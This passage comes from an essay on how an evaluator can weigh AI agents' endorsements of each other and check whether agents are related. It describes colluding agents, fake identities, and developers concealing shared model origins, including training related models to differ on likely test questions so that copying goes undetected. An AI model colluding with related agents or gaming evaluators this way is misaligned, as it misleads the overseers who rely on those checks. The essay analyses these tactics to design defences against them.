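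Endorsements can reduce the number of checks H needs, but only to a limited extent. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at best halve the number of known answers required. If A is no more capable than D, and H would need 200 checks to measure D's accuracy directly, H would still need at least 100 with A's reviews.

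H also has to decide how to combine checks with endorsements. Prost proposes using the lowest of several kinds of evidence, so that enthusiastic reviews can't make up for a failed test as they could in an average. In simulations with artificial data, this made fake identities and groups of colluders lose rank unless they cheated only slightly, but it also made the ranking of honest participants follow quality less closely. Criticisms were rarely settled because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

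### What developers would have to disclose

Any correction based on model families requires knowing which agents are related, and a developer's name isn't enough to establish that. H would need to know each agent's base model and version, the data used for further training, and any other models that supplied answers or labels for that data. The reference works and search tools an agent consults also matter, because two unrelated models can copy the same misprint.

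Much of the information about models' training data is secret, even from researchers who study the models' faults. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject and then answer based on that pattern. Some results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 suggested the same fault, but the researchers could not confirm the cause because they did not know whether either model had been trained on the FlanV2 dataset. An editor who finds the same error in two agents will usually know even less about their training data.

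Disclosure can also put honest developers at a disadvantage. Suppose X sells the model behind B under another company's name. H, who counts each developer as one endorser, now treats A and B as independent, so D's score rises from 0.81 back to 0.883. A developer that admitted the connection would get the lower score. Under a cap on each developer's influence, X would get two allowances instead of one.

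H could remove this advantage by treating all agents of undisclosed origin as one family. That would be unfair to small developers who can't trace everything in their training data, but it would give other developers a reason to publish what they know. H could also test the claims by looking for shared mistakes, as Dong and colleagues do to find undeclared copying.

Such tests are better at revealing a connection than at ruling one out. Dong and colleagues simulated sources that tried to get a false value accepted over the one given by 25 ordinary sources. When the false sources copied 80 percent of their other data from each other, it took about 500 of them to succeed. When they copied only half, they looked independent and six were enough. A developer could similarly train two related models to differ on the questions editors are likely to use as tests. H would be more likely to notice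 the connection by asking new questions on the handbook's subject, but agents that share no mistakes on those questions may still make the same mistake about the next solvent.
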